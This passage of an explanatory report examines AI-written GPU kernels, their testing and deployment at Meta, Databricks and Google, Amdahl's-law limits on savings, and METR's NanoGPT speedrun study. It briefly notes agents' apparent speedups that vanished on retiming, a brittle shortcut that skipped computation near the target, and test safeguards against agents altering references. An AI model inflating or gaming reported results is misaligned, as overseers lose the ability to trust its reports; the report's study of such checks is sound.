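2. It compares the output with a reference program that the agent can't change, and keeps some tests hidden.
3. It times only the correct kernels, treats the baseline the same way, and uses a second or third timer when a result needs confirming.
4. It flags speedups that the chip could not physically achieve, such as 100×.
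5. It times the winners again before any further search builds on them.

By Databricks' own measurements, kernels for parts of Qwen 3.5, a language model with 122 billion parameters, ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM. The one kernel the company describes in detail, which updates the model's running memory as it writes each word, had a smaller speedup of at most 1.6×, for batches of four requests. Databricks gives no speedup for the complete model and does not say that it uses any of the kernels to serve customers. Given the FastKernels results, speedups for separate kernels are weak evidence of a faster service.

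### Fallback, monitoring and maintenance

A kernel written for one input size needs a fallback for other sizes. Meta prepares and tests kernels for each chip in advance, and at run time a small program chooses one based on the input's shape. If none is faster than the PyTorch version, it uses PyTorch. The convolution kernel needs this fallback because, on one large shape outside its target range, it ran at about half the speed of PyTorch's better version. The fallback may also explain why Meta's results list a speedup of 1.0× for a generated kernel that took 0.313 milliseconds when PyTorch took 0.148.

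Choosing a kernel by shape does not protect against wrong results, because the program doesn't check the output of each request. Engineers can therefore start with a limited release, in which they send a small share of requests to servers with the new kernel, compare errors, response times and output quality with the rest, and switch back if something looks wrong. If the kernel isn't batch-invariant, they may also need to recreate the original batch to reproduce a fault. Meta and Databricks presumably have such procedures for all their software, but neither has described how it applies them to generated kernels.

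Even a kernel that keeps working can lose its advantage. Oliaro and colleagues compared two versions of vLLM released 127 days apart. On a B200, the newer version increased the median model's throughput by 7 per cent. GPT-OSS's throughput rose 2.8-fold because support for its 4-bit numbers on that chip had matured. An agent-written kernel that gave a 1.25× speedup over the old version might therefore slow the model down four months later. The update also slowed one large model for text and images by 13 to 17 per cent, depending on the chip.

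Meta's system automatically rebuilds its test environments when compilers and libraries change, and it keeps earlier kernels as starting points for new searches. It's not clear whether Meta also retests the kernels already in service. If it doesn't, a compiler update could introduce an undetected error into a kernel whose source code hasn't changed.

### What companies have not disclosed

Meta says that KernelEvolve optimises code for trillions of requests a day, so generated kernels are in large-scale use. But Meta has not published how many it has installed, how many its engineers rejected or how often a kernel caused a fault after release. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Meta avoids the failures that Oliaro and colleagues found or catches them before release.

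Less is known about using generated kernels in large training runs. Meta reports more than 25 per cent higher training speed for an advertising model on MTIA, and Google used AlphaEvolve's tiling rule in training Gemini. Neither company has published a comparison of the model's error over a full run with the old and new kernels. FastKernels doesn't provide one either, because it covers only finished models.

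A fault is also harder to undo in training. If a service returns a wrong answer, engineers can switch to the old kernel and the next answer will be right, but an error in training carries over into every later step. Engineers would have to go back to a copy of the model saved before the fault began, which is difficult if a small error went unnoticed for weeks. A useful disclosure would therefore include how long the company ran the two kernels side by side, how far the models' errors diverged, and whether it ever had to return to an earlier copy.

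## What faster kernels save in a whole training run or service

A faster kernel shortens only its own part of a training run or service. Suppose a run takes time T and one kernel accounts for a share f of it. If the kernel becomes s times as fast, its part shrinks from fT to fT/s, while everything else still takes (1 − f)T. The new total is

(1 − f)T + fT/s = T − fT(1 − 1/s),

so the run gets shorter by the fraction f(1 − 1/s). This is Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing. Because 1 − 1/s is always below 1, the saving can never exceed f, however fast the kernel becomes:

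| Kernel's share of the time | Saving at 1.23× | At 2× | At 10× | At 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.95% |
| 30% | 5.6% | 15% | 27% | 29.7% |
| 80% | 15% | 40% | 72% | 79.2% |

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 30 per cent of the total running time saves about three times as much time as a hundredfold speedup of one that takes 5 per cent. An engineer should therefore profile the whole model before choosing a kernel to work on.

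The rule also gives a minimum for f when only the total gain is known. Meta raised throughput for its Andromeda model by 60 per cent, so each request now takes 1/1.6, or 62.5 per cent, of the GPU time it took before. The operations that Meta sped up must have taken at least the 37.5 per cent that was saved. If the service keeps its GPUs fully loaded, 625 of them can now do the work of 1,000.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps run one after another, but in a large training run, a GPU often calculates while it exchanges data with other GPUs. If a 10-millisecond calculation and a 9-millisecond exchange start together, doubling the speed of the calculation saves 1 millisecond instead of 5.

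### Google's 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule made a matrix multiplication kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. If the kernel ran at 1.23 times its earlier speed, it had taken 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5 per cent, of the training time. If its running time instead fell by 23 per cent, the share was 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4 per cent. The 1 per cent is probably rounded, and a saving of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent would put the share between about 2 and 8 per cent. On the central estimate, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened Gemini's training by only about 5 per cent.

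Google DeepMind calls such savings "considerable" but does not give a dollar figure. For every $100 million that a company spends on computing for a training run, a 1 per cent saving is worth $1 million. Developing the kernel costs far less than that, even by hand. Meta estimates that a kernel takes two to eight weeks of expert work, which would cost between $12,000 and $48,000 at $150 an hour. The cost of a search matters more to a small project. METR's break-even point of 27 hours covers only time spent on the task that its agents had optimised. If that task takes 5 per cent of a model's running time, the model has to run for 540 hours before the search pays for itself.

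For a large run, the risk of an error in the kernel matters more than the price of the search. Suppose a new kernel saves $1 million on a $100 million run but has a one-in-ten chance of an error that forces the company to repeat a tenth of the training. The expected loss is also $1 million, which cancels the saving.

A small gain saves more if it applies more widely. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. That is almost certainly more than the faster kernel saves, because training Gemini uses only part of those resources.

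### The NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a way to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. It is the budget at which an agent and a human expert would improve a program equally. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the expert would achieve more on a larger one. The method assumes that agents stop finding improvements sooner than people do.

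METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates were too low for the six records whose hours were known, so METR corrected for this and got about 16 hours per 1 per cent. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The real cost could be much higher, since one contestant had spent roughly another 500 hours thinking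 about and discussing ideas in general.

METR then gave six models the code of the 78th record, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 H100s for experiments. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. These are the results for the best two:

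| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed gain | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the gain that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At METR's main estimate of the human cost, a person with the full $10,000 would have gained about 4 per cent, well ahead of either agent. At the highest estimate, Opus 4.8 would have been the better buy for the whole budget. The comparison depends heavily on the human cost, which METR considers very uncertain.

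The agents' results may also understate what AI can do now. METR's set-up encouraged them to run many experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. The starting code already contained some AI-generated improvements, so the agents had fewer easy ones to find. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The study also did not test people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them.

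Little of the agents' work in the contest was on kernels. METR does not give the share, but only one of the ten main changes it lists from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 altered a kernel. GPT-5.5 changed a fused backward pass so that it skipped two large matrix multiplications once the model was within about 0.001 of the target. This gained 0.5 per cent, but the maintainer rejected it as too brittle. Most of the other changes adjusted the training schedule or settings. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way for the CPU to load training data, which GPT-5.5 found by profiling its own runs.

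The speedrun is therefore better evidence of how well agents can improve a whole training program than of how well they write kernels. It also shows how new training methods create a need for new kernels. Contestants first developed Muon for the speedrun, and a fast Muon kernel is now worth having because so many people use the method.

### Whether faster kernels speed up AI development

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has already helped make Gemini's training faster. If better models write better kernels that make the next models cheaper to train, each generation could speed up the next. The evidence suggests that gains are small on mature code and larger on new model designs and chips.

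Each further speedup of the same kernel saves less time. If a kernel takes 5.3 per cent of training time, the share estimated for Gemini's, the first 1.23× speedup saves 1 per cent of the original training time, the second saves another 0.8 per cent, and ten in a row save only 4.7 per cent in total. The hardware limit would probably end the series much sooner, since a kernel that already runs at 80 per cent of the chip's peak can become at most 1.25 times as fast.

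Speeding up a kernel shortens only that kernel's share of the total time, so the speedups of different kernels don't multiply. If two kernels take 30 and 20 per cent of the time and both become twice as fast, the total falls by 25 per cent, a speedup of 1.33× rather than 4×. Small gains can still add up to a large one if engineers keep finding improvements. After the 19th record in the NanoGPT speedrun, no single change gained more than 8 per cent, but together the changes cut the training time by 57 per cent.

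#### Experiments and new chips

Code that nobody has tuned leaves much more room for improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude must speed up a program that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The speedrun also involves training a small model, but Opus 4.8's 1.5 per cent gain there was on code that people had been improving for almost two years. Anthropic warns that the 52× is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends so much on the starting code.

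Researchers write a lot of untuned code, since they try many designs and soon drop most of them. Computing power limits how many they can try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. If faster kernels cut the compute for each experiment by 20 per cent, the same amount of compute allows 25 per cent more experiments. This works only when an experiment runs long enough, or later experiments are similar enough to reuse the kernel, for the savings to exceed the compute used to find it.

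Adopting a new chip more quickly could bring a larger gain. Software updates raised GPT-OSS's throughput on the B200 2.8-fold in about four months. A company whose agents did the same work in a week would have had that extra capacity for most of the four months. The advantage would end once everyone else's software caught up.

Faster kernels do not remove every limit on AI progress. Anthropic lists chip production, the electricity grid and the bandwidth between chips among the possible limits. If a training run spends 30 per cent of its time waiting for data from other chips, even infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only 3.3 times as fast. Better communication kernels can shorten some of that wait, but they can't move data faster than the connection allows.

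#### Engineers' time

Agents could also speed up development by taking over engineers' work. OpenAI estimates that from 1 August to 18 October 2026 its agents succeeded without human help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Writing serving code is closer to kernel work than monitoring is, though it includes much else, such as grouping users' requests. The 25 per cent figure is consistent with the FastKernels results, in which kernels that passed their own tests often failed in a complete model.

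A 25 per cent success rate can still be useful if failed attempts use few resources. Four independent attempts would produce at least one success 68 per cent of the time, but in practice an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, which lowers that chance. The team also needs a test that can identify the successful version.

The agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

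Amdahl's law applies to staff time too. If kernel work took up 5 per cent of a laboratory's staff time and agents took over all of it, the staff could do about 5 per cent more of everything else. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly a fivefold speedup of research labour. Kernel-writing agents could therefore supply only a small part of such an acceleration. Anthropic has already hit a similar limit, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

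AI help of all kinds may be having a larger effect. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. The estimate covers far more than kernels, so it doesn't measure how much they contributed. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
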